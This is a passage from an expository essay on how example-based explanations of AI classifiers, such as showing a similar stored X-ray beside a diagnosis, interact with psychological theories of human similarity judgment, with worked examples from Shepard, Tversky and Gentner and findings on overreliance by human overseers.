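# Human similarity judgments and the reliability of example-based explanations for AI oversight

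## What is an explanation by similar cases?

An example-based explanation justifies or clarifies an AI model's output by showing other cases. For example, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) might label chest X-rays "normal" or "pneumonia". When a doctor gives it a new image, the screen shows the label "pneumonia" next to an older X-ray of a patient with pneumonia, taken from the model's training data. The older image serves as the reason for the label, since the two images are alike and so should get the same diagnosis. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the general form of this argument with a picture of a cat, which gets its label because "similar images I saw in the past were also cat".

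A doctor cannot read a diagnosis from the millions of numbers inside a neural network, but can compare two X-rays. The software picks the older X-ray by arithmetic on numbers inside the model, while the doctor judges the match by eye. The similarity gap is the difference between what a model treats as similar and what people judge to be similar. How much the doctor can learn from the older X-ray depends on the size of that gap.

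### How software picks the case

A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called the image's embedding. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) ran experiments on this X-ray task in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*. They took the list from the last layer before the network's output and measured the distance between two images' lists. Their lists have up to 512 numbers, but two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic.

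Suppose the new X-ray has the embedding (6, 5) and the training collection holds four images. We use the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between embeddings, found by subtracting their numbers pair by pair, squaring the differences, adding the squares and taking the square root.

| Stored X-ray | Diagnosis | Embedding | Distance from the new X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | pneumonia | (7, 6) | √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 |
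| B | pneumonia | (9, 9) | √(3² + 4²) = 5.00 |
| C | normal | (4, 4) | √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24 |
| D | normal | (2, 1) | √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.66 |

A is the nearest neighbour, the stored case whose embedding is closest to that of the new input, so the system displays A. Neither number in an embedding has to correspond to anything a radiologist would name, because the network learns both numbers through training that rewards it for correct labels.

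The software always returns the nearest stored case, even when that case is far from the new one. If the new X-ray had been at (60, 50), far from everything in the collection, the software would have returned B at a distance of about 65, and the screen would have looked the same. In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of the field, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) raise this as a practical limit of the method, since the retrieved case may be too distant to be relevant where training data are sparse.

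### Kinds of example

Nearest neighbours are the simplest kind. In most systems, the software looks them up after the model has produced its label, so the classifier did not use A to reach the label "pneumonia". The wording "because similar images were also pneumonia" suggests that it did. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes exceptions, in which the system predicts the most common label among the neighbours, so the cases shown do determine the answer.

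A prototype is a stored case, or part of one, that a model also uses to make its decision, by comparing new inputs with it. ProtoPNet, an image classifier that Poché and colleagues describe, compares patches of a new picture with patches stored from training pictures. It then multiplies each similarity score by a learned weight that links the stored patch to a class. Many authors use "prototype" more loosely, for any case that represents its class well, whether or not the model compares anything with it.

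Counterfactual cases show what would have received a different answer. For the new X-ray, the natural counterfactual is the closest stored case that the model labels differently. In the table that is C, assuming that the model labels all four stored images correctly. A doctor can then ask what separates the new image from C. Stored counterfactuals are often poor because a real collection seldom holds a case that differs in just one respect, so most methods generate an artificial case instead. A semi-factual, which is less well known, is a distant case that still gets the same label ("even if the image had looked like this, the answer would be pneumonia"). Distance alone would select B, which lies on the side away from the normal cases and so does not show where pneumonia ends. Poché and colleagues therefore want a semi-factual to lie in the direction of the boundary between the classes.

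The remaining kind comes from training-data attribution, which estimates which training examples contributed to a model's output. The direct test is to remove one example, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. Doing this for every image in a large collection would take too much computation, so researchers approximate it mathematically. The highest-ranked examples need not resemble the new case. Some of these methods give more weight to training examples that the model fits badly, so a mislabelled scan, for instance, can rank high. Poché and colleagues judge such examples more relevant to the model than plain neighbours but harder for people to interpret.

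### Justifying an answer, or leaving it open

Liu and colleagues distinguish two purposes that the same neighbours can serve. In justification, the software shows the model's label and the nearest case from the predicted class. In neutral decision support, it withholds the label and shows the nearest case from every class. For the new X-ray, the software would show the word "pneumonia" and image A as justification, or images A and C side by side as neutral support, leaving the doctor to decide.

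Restricting the search to the predicted class can hide evidence that the prediction is wrong. Suppose the classifier had mistakenly labelled the new X-ray "normal". Justification would then have shown the doctor C, the nearest normal case, at a distance of 2.24, but not the pneumonia case that lay closer, at 1.41. Neutral support would have shown the pneumonia case too. Justification finds support for any label that has at least one training example, even if the label is wrong.

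Neutral support can also be used to steer people, since somebody has to choose the cases. Liu and colleagues describe a "persuasive" policy that pairs the nearest case of the predicted class with the *farthest* case of the other class, here A with D. Almost any new case would seem to match A well when the only alternative is D. They use the policy only to test embeddings and warn that in practice it would probably lead people to accept wrong answers.

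Suresh and colleagues built a display that falls between the two. It shows physicians the neighbours of a heartbeat recording, whatever their class, and how many belong to each class. A split among the neighbours indicates that the model is uncertain. In a study with 14 physicians, participants used the differences between neighbours of different classes to work out why the model might be uncertain between two diagnoses.

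### Faithful to the model, recognisable to the person

A case that justifies a label must be faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the model's output, and the person must be able to see the resemblance. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) make the same distinction for explanations in general, between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other.

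A classifier's judgments of similarity can differ from people's because classifiers often rely on patterns that people find odd or cannot perceive. The classifier's true nearest neighbour may then look nothing like the new image, as Liu and colleagues found with a highly accurate butterfly-and-moth classifier. A second model, trained to imitate human similarity judgments, could choose a picture that looks much more like the new image. But that model had no part in the classifier's decision, and Liu and colleagues say of such a display that "it becomes persuasion rather than justification".

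Comparing raw pixels has the same defect. Hanawa and colleagues test for it by replacing the trained model with an untrained one whose internal numbers are random, then checking whether the ranking of similar cases changes. A ranking by pixels stays the same because it doesn't use the model, so it can't explain why the model chose its label.

Even a faithful neighbour that looks right can mislead a person about why the model treats two cases as similar. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round. A person may think the colour matters when the model is using the shape. The objects are similar on either basis, but the person will have a false idea of how the model will treat a red square.

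Even a careful viewer cannot tell that a case is unfaithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this is true of explanations in general, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) points out that, with nearest neighbours, a person also cannot easily confirm that the case shown is the nearest one without access to the whole stored set.

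Good results do not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the explanations that highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. They suggest that the worst case may be a judge who mistakes a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction about reoffending for the model's real reasoning.

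### The overseer's two errors

An overseer is a person who must decide whether to accept, reject or investigate a model's output, like the doctor with the X-ray. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output. Raees and Papangelis (2026) use the term under-reliance for the opposite error, rejecting a correct output, in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance.

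The similarity gap can lead users to accept a wrong label because the picture shown with it looks convincingly similar, or to reject a correct label because the picture seems unrelated. Hanawa and colleagues expect users who see seemingly unrelated pictures to start ignoring a model even when its predictions are accurate.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports how often people rejected correct advice and followed incorrect advice in an experiment with an AI that combines several types of data. The advice was correct in 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%. By subtraction, they followed correct advice in 54.2% and incorrect advice in 15.3%.

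| Share of all trials | Advice correct | Advice incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Participant accepted it | 54.2% | 15.3% (overreliance) |
| Participant overrode it | 20.8% (wrongful rejection) | 9.7% |

Participants accepted about 72% of the correct advice and 61% of the incorrect advice, so they could only barely tell the two apart. Adding explanations and a breakdown of the advice raised the share of trials that people handled correctly from 61.8% to 66.9%. This gain came from accepting more advice of both kinds, which raises accuracy when most advice is correct. Participants got no better at spotting bad advice. Somebody who accepted everything would have scored 75% and caught no errors. A rise in overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence of better oversight, and the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect advice have to be considered separately.

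Which error is worse depends on what happens after a rejection. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) treats overreliance as the more serious error for community health workers, because a worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on training, supervisors and colleagues, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. This reasoning holds only if the fallback is sound. If the doctor rejects a correct diagnosis of pneumonia and has no other way of finding the disease, the patient goes home untreated.

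### Why examples feel natural

People often reason from past cases, and doctors do so as part of their work. Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues surveyed 46 radiologists and trainees for *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026). Eighteen said that examples of similar cases sometimes helped them decide, and 15 more said that they helped in most cases.

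The fullest account of the appeal comes from interviews by Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) in *EUCA*, a framework for designing explanations for people without technical training. In 2019 they showed 32 laypeople from around Vancouver cards with twelve forms of explanation, including similar examples, charts of important features, and decision rules. The cards dealt with imagined decisions such as selling a house, checking one's risk of diabetes or identifying a bird. Participants understood similar examples with almost no explanation, and one compared them to "how humans make decisions". The examples could also affect people emotionally. A participant who had thought 33 was too young for diabetes read about a similar person who had the disease, and said that the example "kind of got me in the gut" and that maybe the prediction was accurate.

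Participants had more trouble with other kinds of example. Most did not understand that a typical example differed from a similar one, and some could not make sense of counterfactuals. Similar examples also confused people when the cases on one card had different predictions. This is a difficulty for neutral support, which deliberately shows cases with different labels.

Two details of the study show that this ease proves little. Participants noticed that similar examples gave hardly any information about how the AI reached its decision, and Jin and colleagues observed that participants filled in a process of their own by comparing the cases. The cards were also mock-ups with placeholder content that the researchers had written by hand, so the example that persuaded the 33-year-old did not reflect any model's reasoning.

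Designers tend to count trust as a benefit in itself. Microsoft lists "builds user trust in the system" among the advantages of explaining by similar examples, and warns that the criteria for similarity may not be meaningful to users. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that in 24 of 33 assessments, explanations of various kinds raised clinicians' trust or confidence. In one of the studies it covers, diagnostic accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% with example-based explanations.

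*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared trust with performance. Participants judged whether plates of food exceeded a given fat content, with recommendations from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. The AI explained each recommendation with either four pictures of similar plates or a list of ingredients. When the recommendation was wrong, participants answered correctly 63% of the time with the pictures and 48% with the lists. Yet 65% of participants said they trusted the AI with the lists more.

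When the same researchers had 11 people do the task in person while thinking aloud, ten found the pictures easier to understand. Many also said the pictures made errors easier to spot, yet they accepted wrong recommendations more often with pictures than with lists. Eleven people are too few to overturn the larger experiment's results, but their comments show how the mistake happens. Some had not noticed that the food on the plate differed from the food in the examples, and others had noticed but thought it was similar enough.

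## How do distance and shared features shape human similarity judgments?

Psychologists have two main theories of how people judge whether two things are similar. In one, items lie at various distances from each other in the mind, and people treat near ones as alike. In the other, people weigh the features that two things share against the features that set them apart. The theories differ on, for example, whether comparing X-ray A with X-ray B gives the same result as comparing B with A.

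### Distance in a psychological space

Roger Shepard, a psychologist at Stanford, published the best-known distance theory in 1987 and restated it in *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world* (1994). He treats each item as a point in a psychological space, where nearby points stand for items that people find alike. His subject is generalization, which means expecting one thing to share a property of another. Someone who fell ill after eating one mushroom, for example, has to decide which other mushrooms to avoid. Shepard's law is that the probability of generalizing falls off roughly exponentially with the distance d between the two items:

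g(d) = exp(−kd)

The constant k sets how fast the probability falls with distance. With k = 0.5, the probability is 61% at a distance of 1, 37% at 2, 14% at 4 and 2% at 8. Each extra unit of distance lowers the probability by about 39% of its previous value, so most of the drop happens at short distances.

Suppose the distances between X-rays in the earlier table were distances in a doctor's psychological space. Considering each stored image separately, the doctor would put the probability that the new X-ray shares its diagnosis at 49% for A, 33% for C, 8% for B and 6% for D. For the far-off X-ray, whose nearest neighbour was about 65 units away, the probability would be practically zero. A nearest-neighbour search uses only the order of the distances, whereas a person who follows Shepard's law also responds to their size.

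The distances in the table came from a network, and the distances in a doctor's mind may be different. To estimate distances in people's minds, psychologists collect similarity judgments for every pair of items, then use multidimensional scaling to arrange the items as points, with similar items close together. Physical measurements are a poor substitute for these judgments. Violet and red light sit at opposite ends of the visible range of wavelengths, yet people find them more alike than either is to green. When Shepard applied multidimensional scaling to people's similarity data for 14 pure colours, the points fell on a circle, with violet and red near each other. Similarity declined exponentially with distance between the points, as did the responses of pigeons that had learned to respond to particular colours.

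The way people combine differences across several properties can also change which case is nearest. Shepard expects straight-line distance to work for properties that people perceive as a whole. For properties that people can easily separate, such as the colour and shape of a figure, he expects the differences to add up. For example, one stored case might differ from a new case by 3 on each of two properties, while another differs by 5 on just one. The first is nearer by straight-line distance (4.24 versus 5), but the second is nearer when the differences are added (5 versus 6).

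### Why the curve bends

Shepard derived the exponential shape from a person's uncertainty about which items share a property. Someone who finds that an item has an important property can assume that other items of its kind have it too, and that these items fill a region of the psychological space. The region includes the item already found, but its size, shape and exact position are unknown. The closer a second item is to the first, the more likely it is to fall inside the region and so have the property.

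In one dimension, the region is an interval of some length s. Of all the positions where the interval covers the first item, a fraction 1 − d/s also cover a second item at distance d. If d is greater than s, no position covers both. For any one length, the fraction falls in a straight line as d increases, until it reaches zero. The curve appears only when the person averages over lengths. For example, the interval might be 1, 2 or 4 units long, with equal probability.

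| Distance | If length is 1 | If length is 2 | If length is 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average falls by 0.58 over the first unit of distance and by only 0.25 over the second, because the short intervals drop out first.

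Shepard replaces the three lengths with every possible length. If p(s) is the probability density of length s, given that the interval covers the first item, then g(d) is the integral of p(s)(1 − d/s) over all lengths greater than d. Any reasonable choice of p(s) gives a curve close to an exponential, and the choice that assumes least about the interval's length gives an exact one. Under that choice, the density of lengths before the person sees any item is proportional to exp(−ks). An interval's chance of covering the first item is proportional to its length, so after the person sees that item, p(s) is k²s·exp(−ks). Multiplying by (1 − d/s) gives k²(s − d)·exp(−ks), which integrates to exp(−kd) over all lengths greater than d.

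Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, built this reasoning into a small neural network with 20 stimuli along a line. After training on stimulus 10, the network's response to the others fell off exponentially on both sides. When the researchers then rewarded a response to stimulus 12 but not to stimulus 9, the response dropped sharply on the side of stimulus 9. A case with a different label can therefore show where a region ends.

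### Tests with ordinary pictures

Most of the early evidence came from small sets of simple stimuli, such as colours, geometric shapes and Morse code signals. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, tested the law on 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables. They used 214,200 similarity ratings from an earlier study and collected another 390,819 judgments from 2,406 people in the United States. The participants judged how likely the animal in one picture was to have "enzyme X132" if the animal in another picture had it. The enzyme was fictitious, so technical knowledge did not help.

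The researchers used multidimensional scaling to place the pictures in a four-dimensional space and fitted curves to the judgments. Multidimensional scaling already assumes that similarity declines with distance, so only the shape of the decline tests the law. The table shows how much of the variation in the scores each curve explained.

| | Similarity: straight line | Similarity: exponential | Enzyme: straight line | Enzyme: exponential |
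|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 78% | 85% | 50% | 52% |
| Fruits | 44% | 58% | 30% | 32% |
| Vegetables | 51% | 65% | 18% | 20% |

The exponential fitted better than the straight line throughout, but a quadratic curve did almost as well, so these data are better evidence for a steep early fall than for the exponential in particular. Other tests also leave the exact shape of the curve in doubt. In Alvarez's *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization*, people made up names for unfamiliar objects, and the chance of two objects getting the same name fell exponentially as they became less alike. *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025) examined how ways of describing abstract tangram figures spread to figures that the speakers had not discussed. A quadratic curve fitted those data best, the exponential fitted somewhat less well, and the straight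 line fitted worst.

The enzyme question is closer to the doctor's task than the similarity question is, since the doctor also has to infer something that no one can see directly. Distance explained the enzyme answers least well, partly because the ratings were noisy. When Marjieh and colleagues randomly split the ratings in half, the halves correlated at 0.89 for the similarity of animals but only 0.19 for enzymes in vegetables. Similarity ratings correlated with the enzyme answers at 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and 0.36 for vegetables. So an overseer may agree that two cases look alike but still doubt that they share a diagnosis.

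### More than one example

Shepard's formula covers generalization from a single example, but many explanations show several. A Bayesian extension of his theory covers these cases by calculating how probable the examples would be under each candidate region. If somebody draws examples at random from the true region, each example is more probable when the region is small, because a small region contains fewer possible examples. For a region of size |h|, the probability of each example is 1/|h|, and the probability of n examples is (1/|h|)^n.

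Suppose two candidate regions, one of size 10 and one of size 40 that contains it, start out equally likely. After one example that falls in both, the odds favour the small region by 4 to 1, and a new item that lies only in the large region has a 20% chance of sharing the property. After three examples in both regions, the odds are 64 to 1 and the chance is down to 1.5%. Several examples close together should therefore make people less willing to generalize beyond them.

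This depends on how the examples were chosen. If the choice didn't depend on the size of the region, all three examples fit both candidates equally well, so the odds stay even and the new item has a 50% chance. This applies to nearest neighbours, which lie close together because the software picked them for being close to the new case. Their closeness is not evidence of how varied the class is. A doctor who mistakes three near-identical pneumonia X-rays for a random sample will think pneumonia looks more uniform than it does.

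The Bayesian version also doesn't require items to be points in a space. A candidate region can be any set of items, including all the items that share some feature. This makes it similar to the feature-based theory of similarity, which began as a criticism of distance-based models.

### Matching features

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, accepted that points in a space might suit colours and tones. Faces and countries, he thought, were easier to describe by many qualitative features than by a few dimensions. His contrast model scores the similarity of a to b as

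S(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

Here a is the subject of the comparison and b is the referent, the thing to which a person compares it. A and B are their sets of features. A∩B contains the features that both have, A−B those that only a has, and B−A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is. In the simplest version it counts them, but a vivid or familiar feature can count for more, and its weight can change with context. The numbers θ, α and β, none of them negative, set how much the shared features add and how much each side's unshared features subtract. Only comparisons between scores matter, so a score below zero has no special meaning. (The same formula is the basis of the neural networks that Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning (2025) present in *Tversky Neural Networks*.)

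Tversky supposed that people focus on the subject of a comparison, which makes α greater than β. For example, a new X-ray might have three noticeable features: a hazy patch, a blurred diaphragm and a curved spine. The cited X-ray has six: the hazy patch and blurred diaphragm that both X-rays share, plus fluid, an enlarged heart, a pacemaker and a healed rib. In this example, f counts features, θ = 2, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2.

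- How similar is the new case to the cited one? 2×2 − 0.6×1 − 0.2×4 = 2.6
- How similar is the cited case to the new one? 2×2 − 0.6×4 − 0.2×1 = 1.4

Both questions compare the same images, but in the second the four extra features belong to the subject, so each lowers the score by 0.6 instead of 0.2. If α and β were equal, the two scores would be equal. Tversky expects this for a question with no direction, such as how similar the two X-rays are to each other.

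A distance theory predicts the same answer to both questions. The two theories also differ on shared details. If both patients had pacemakers, the contrast model would add θ to the score, but the distance between the X-rays would not change because their difference on a pacemaker dimension would be zero. According to Tversky, a doctor could therefore find two X-rays more alike because of a shared detail irrelevant to the diagnosis, unless the doctor gives that detail no weight.

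Tversky tested how well listed features predict similarity by having 40 people list the features of 12 vehicles and 48 others rate the similarity of every pair. The number of shared features correlated with the ratings at 0.68, and the number of unshared features at −0.36. When he accounted for how many people had mentioned each feature, shared and unshared features together correlated with the ratings at 0.87.

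### The evidence against distance

Any measure of distance has to obey three rules, and Tversky challenged all of them. His best evidence is against symmetry, the rule that a is as far from b as b is from a. He put together 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent than the other. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse. That might be only a habit of speech, so he asked two groups of 77 to rate similarity on a 20-point scale, with the countries in opposite orders. Average ratings were significantly higher when people rated how similar the less prominent country was to the more prominent one than when they rated the reverse. He found the same result with pairs of geometric figures.

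One experiment used confusions between letters instead of similarity ratings. Thirty-two people saw two letters flash up one after the other, each for about a thousandth of a second, and pressed a key to report whether they were the same. One letter of each pair was a standard that they knew in advance. In some pairs one letter contained the other, as E contains F. People mistook the two for the same letter 17.1% of the time when the more complex letter was the standard and 12.4% when the simpler one was. Tversky found a similar pattern in older data on Morse code, where the average difference was 3.3 percentage points. The Morse data are weaker support because he had to assume that listeners compared the first signal with the second.

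These effects are reliable but modest, and Tversky called symmetry a useful approximation in many contexts. They occur with simple stimuli as well as with rich concepts such as countries. In *Rating the similarity of simple perceptual stimuli*, people rated colour patches before and after an unrelated task that showed some of the colours ten times as often as others. Their ratings were significantly more asymmetric afterwards. Seeing some things more often than others can therefore create an asymmetry, which might matter for a doctor who sees one kind of case every day and another twice a year.

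Minimality is the rule that every item is at distance zero from itself and that nothing is closer to it. This implies that all items are equally similar to themselves. But in experiments, people recognize some identical pairs as "same" more often than others, and they sometimes mistake an item for another more often than they identify it correctly. These results violate minimality if the rate of confusion measures similarity, which Tversky accepts for the sake of argument.

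The triangle inequality means that a detour can never be shorter than the direct route. If a is near b and b is near c, then a cannot be very far from c. In Tversky's example, Jamaica resembles Cuba because they are close on the map, and Cuba resembled Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia hardly resemble each other. He did not regard this as a refutation, because ratings have no fixed zero. Suppose people rate the three differences as 2, 3 and 9, so that the detour (5) is shorter than the direct route (9). Adding 5 to every rating gives 7, 8 and 14, which makes the detour (15) longer than the direct route (14).

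Another of Tversky's findings is also hard to explain if similarity is only closeness, because the more similar of two pairs would then have to be the less different. He asked one group whether West and East Germany or Ceylon and Nepal were more similar, and asked another group which pair was more different. In the first group, 67% chose the Germanys as more similar, while 70% of the second group chose them as more different. Tversky's explanation is that people knew many shared and many unshared features of the two Germanys, and gave the shared ones more weight when judging similarity. An overseer asked how a case is like the cited one may therefore reach a different verdict than if asked how it differs.

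### How distance models recover

Distance models can account for asymmetric judgments by combining a symmetric similarity with a bias for each item. Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, describes a general model of this kind, which Holman proposed in 1979 and Nosofsky reviewed in 1991. It adds a separate number for each item to the pair's symmetric similarity. Johannesson's version is simpler. It multiplies the symmetric similarity by the prominence of the referent and divides by the prominence of the subject. If the symmetric similarity is 10 and the prominences are 1 for the cited case and 0.8 for the new one, the similarity of the new case to the cited case is 12.5, and the similarity of the cited case to the new one is 8.

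Johannesson had six people rate all 72 ordered pairs of nine countries. His model's error was 0.043, against 0.154 for a model that gave both directions the same score. But a model with extra parameters will nearly always fit better, and people who rate a pair twice may give different answers by chance. In a harder test, Johannesson hid some of the ratings and used the models to predict them. For the countries, the models with biases matched or beat the symmetric model's best result only when about 15 or fewer of the 72 ratings were missing.

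Some algebra shows how near the two sides are on asymmetry. If the prominence of a set of features is the sum of its parts, then f(A−B) equals f(A) − f(A∩B), and Tversky's formula becomes

S(a,b) = (θ + α + β)f(A∩B) − αf(A) − βf(B)

The first term is the same in both directions, and each of the others depends on only one item, so this is a symmetric similarity with two biases. For the X-rays it gives 5.6 − 1.8 − 1.2 = 2.6, as before. Asymmetric ratings therefore don't prove that people compare features, since a distance with suitable biases can produce them too.

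Attention weights can explain apparent violations of the triangle inequality. They multiply each dimension by the attention a person gives it, which stretches the space in some directions and shrinks it in others. For example, Jamaica might score (1, 1) on location and politics, Cuba (2, 9) and Russia (10, 10). Someone who thinks only of location puts Jamaica 1 unit from Cuba, while someone who thinks only of politics puts Cuba 1 unit from Russia. Jamaica and Russia are 9 apart on both dimensions, so they stay far apart however a person divides attention between the two. Each comparison obeys the rules of distance, and the apparent violation arises only from mixing comparisons made with different weights. Unless researchers can fix the weights beforehand, however, they can adjust them to fit almost any set of judgments.

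Feature theories have a similar freedom, because someone has to choose the features. Tversky conceded that every test of his assumptions also tests the chosen list of features. The critique *On the similarity of features* goes further and argues that people pick out features by judging similarity. To say that two X-rays share a "hazy patch", a doctor must already have judged the patches alike.

### Resemblance and inference

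Tversky also gave a ratio version of his formula, with scores between 0 and 1. For one choice of weights, it reduces to f(A∩B)/f(A), the share of a's features that b also has. The Bayesian extension gives the same fraction if a is the known case and the hidden property is equally likely to go with any of a's features. The cited X-ray has six features, the new one has three, and they share two, so the chance that the cited diagnosis carries over to the new case is 2/6, or 33%. If the new case were the one with the known diagnosis, the chance that the cited case shared it would be 2/3, or 67%.

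This asymmetry runs the opposite way from the one in similarity ratings. A doctor naturally asks how similar the new X-ray is to the cited one, and in the worked example that direction gives the higher score, 2.6 against 1.4. But the doctor has to infer the new diagnosis from the cited case, which is the weaker direction for inference. The four features that the new X-ray lacks barely lower the similarity score, although the diagnosis might have depended on any of them. This follows from the two formulas, not from an experiment, and a radiologist who knows that a healed rib has nothing to do with pneumonia would not weight all six features equally. Someone without that knowledge is more easily misled by a detailed cited case.

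## How do relations, context and expertise change what looks similar?

The contrast model treats an X-ray as a list of features, such as a hazy patch and a blurred diaphragm, and leaves out how they are connected. If the patch lies against the diaphragm, it may be causing the blur, and a doctor who knows this sees one finding where the list has two. Since the 1980s, psychologists have found that people compare such connections as well as features. Which features and connections they compare depends partly on the other items in front of them and on what they already know.

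### Matching by role

In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) divides what people know about a situation into attributes and relations. An attribute describes one object ("the sun is yellow"), and a relation links two or more ("the planet revolves around the sun"). Relations can also link other relations, as in "the planet revolves around the sun because the sun attracts it".

"The hydrogen atom is like our solar system" is an analogy. A listener matches the nucleus to the sun and the electron to a planet, then carries over the relations between them and ignores attributes such as the sun's yellow color. "A sunflower looks like the sun" is the opposite kind of match, because the two share attributes but no relations. *Relational Visual Similarity* (Nguyen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) gives a photographic example of relational similarity, in which a row of burning matches resembles a ripening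 banana because both change in stages over time.

Only some relations carry over in an analogy. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planet, but only the difference in mass matters to the analogy with the atom, because mass, unlike temperature, belongs to a connected system with attraction, distance and orbit. Gentner calls this preference for connected relations the systematicity principle.

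Matching cases by their attributes can lead to a different cited case than matching them by their relations. Suppose a new X-ray shows a large, bright, round patch that touches the heart and so blurs the heart's edge. A patch behind the heart would have left the edge sharp. The collection holds two cases that could be cited, E and F.

| | New X-ray | Case E | Case F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of patch | large | large | small |
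| Brightness | bright | bright | faint |
| Shape | round | round | ragged |
| Position | touches the heart | lies behind the heart | touches the diaphragm |
| Effect | contact blurs the heart's edge | heart's edge stays sharp | contact blurs the diaphragm's edge |

Case E shares three attributes with the new X-ray but neither relation. Case F shares no attributes, but it shares both relations if the viewer pairs the diaphragm with the heart. If every match counts equally, E is more similar to the new X-ray, with three matches to F's two. A feature list would widen the gap, because it would treat "touches the heart" and "touches the diaphragm" as different features, leaving F with no matches. Gentner's rules for analogy ignore attributes, so under them F is more similar, with two matches to E's none.

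### Do people really compare this way?

Gentner's theory was about analogies, and Markman and Gentner (1993), in *Structural Alignment during Similarity Comparisons*, tested whether ordinary similarity judgments work the same way. They use "structural alignment" to mean pairing the parts of two things according to their roles. Each part can have at most one partner, and if two relations match, the things they link must match too.

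The researchers drew eight pairs of scenes in which looks and roles conflicted. In one pair, the first picture shows a man giving food to a woman, and the second shows a woman giving food to a squirrel. The experimenter pointed to the woman in the first picture and asked which thing in the second went with her. The woman in the second picture looks like her, but the squirrel has the same role, since both receive food.

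Students matched by role 42% of the time when they answered straight away and 69% of the time when they had first rated how similar the two pictures were. Familiarity does not explain the difference, because students who had studied each picture on its own for five seconds matched by role only 44% of the time. Each of these groups had just 12 students, but a second experiment with 24 per group gave similar results, with 69% after rating similarity and 47% without. Another group in that experiment first rated the pictures' artistic merit, which also requires a careful look, and matched by role only 39% of the time. Comparing the pictures therefore seems to be what draws attention to roles.

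Even after comparing, students still matched by looks in nearly a third of cases, although the drawings told clear stories. Markman and Gentner also ran a computer model of alignment on the squirrel pair. It scored the match by role at 12.94 and the match by looks at 11.28. In this model, adding detail to the two women or simplifying the story would raise the looks score relative to the role score, and could make it the higher of the two.

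Displaying a new case beside a cited one invites the same kind of comparison, but memory may work differently. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) reports that early research found people tend to recall past cases that share surface features, rather than relations, with the current one, though other researchers later disputed this. If the early finding is right, software could show a doctor a relevant case that the doctor had seen but would not have recalled.

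### The differences people notice

Alignment also affects which differences people notice. An alignable difference is between corresponding parts, such as the prices of a hotel and a motel. A nonalignable difference is a feature of one item that has no counterpart in the other. Gentner and Markman give the example "You read a magazine, but you do not read a kitten" in *Structural Alignment in Comparison*.

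In one experiment, 32 students received a sheet with 20 pairs of similar words and 20 pairs of dissimilar ones, and had five minutes to write one difference for as many pairs as possible. On average, they wrote a difference for 11.44 similar pairs but only 5.88 dissimilar ones, even though dissimilar pairs such as magazine and kitten differ in almost every way.

| Average number of differences listed | Similar pairs | Dissimilar pairs |
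|---|---|---|
| Alignable | 8.97 | 3.88 |
| Nonalignable | 2.47 | 2.00 |

The students might have found the similar pairs more interesting, so in a second experiment each student saw only one kind of pair, 40 in all. The averages were 18.42 for similar pairs and 13.79 for dissimilar ones.

This is a reason for an overseer to prefer a close contrasting case to a distant one. In the earlier table of stored X-rays, C should make it easier than D to see how the new image differs from a normal one. But an overseer may still miss a feature that has no counterpart in the other image. A difference in heart size is easy to find because both X-rays show a heart, but the overseer might miss a small shadow that appears only in the new image. In Tversky's formula, by contrast, every unshared feature lowers similarity according to its prominence, whether or not it has a counterpart. However, the experiments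 used words, and an unmatched object in a picture may be noticed for other reasons, such as its brightness.

### Similar in what respect?

Whether E or F is more similar to the new X-ray depends on what the comparison is for. The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought this was true of similarity in general, and called similarity "a pretender, an imposter, a quack". Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) set out his objection and reply to it in *Respects for Similarity*.

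According to Goodman, calling two things similar is uninformative unless we say how they are similar, and once we do, the word "similar" adds nothing. Any two things share countless properties and differ in countless others. Two X-rays, for example, may come from the same hospital and month and have the same file size. If Mary says that John is similar to Bill, the listener learns little until she adds that both are keen chess players, which she could have said without calling them similar.

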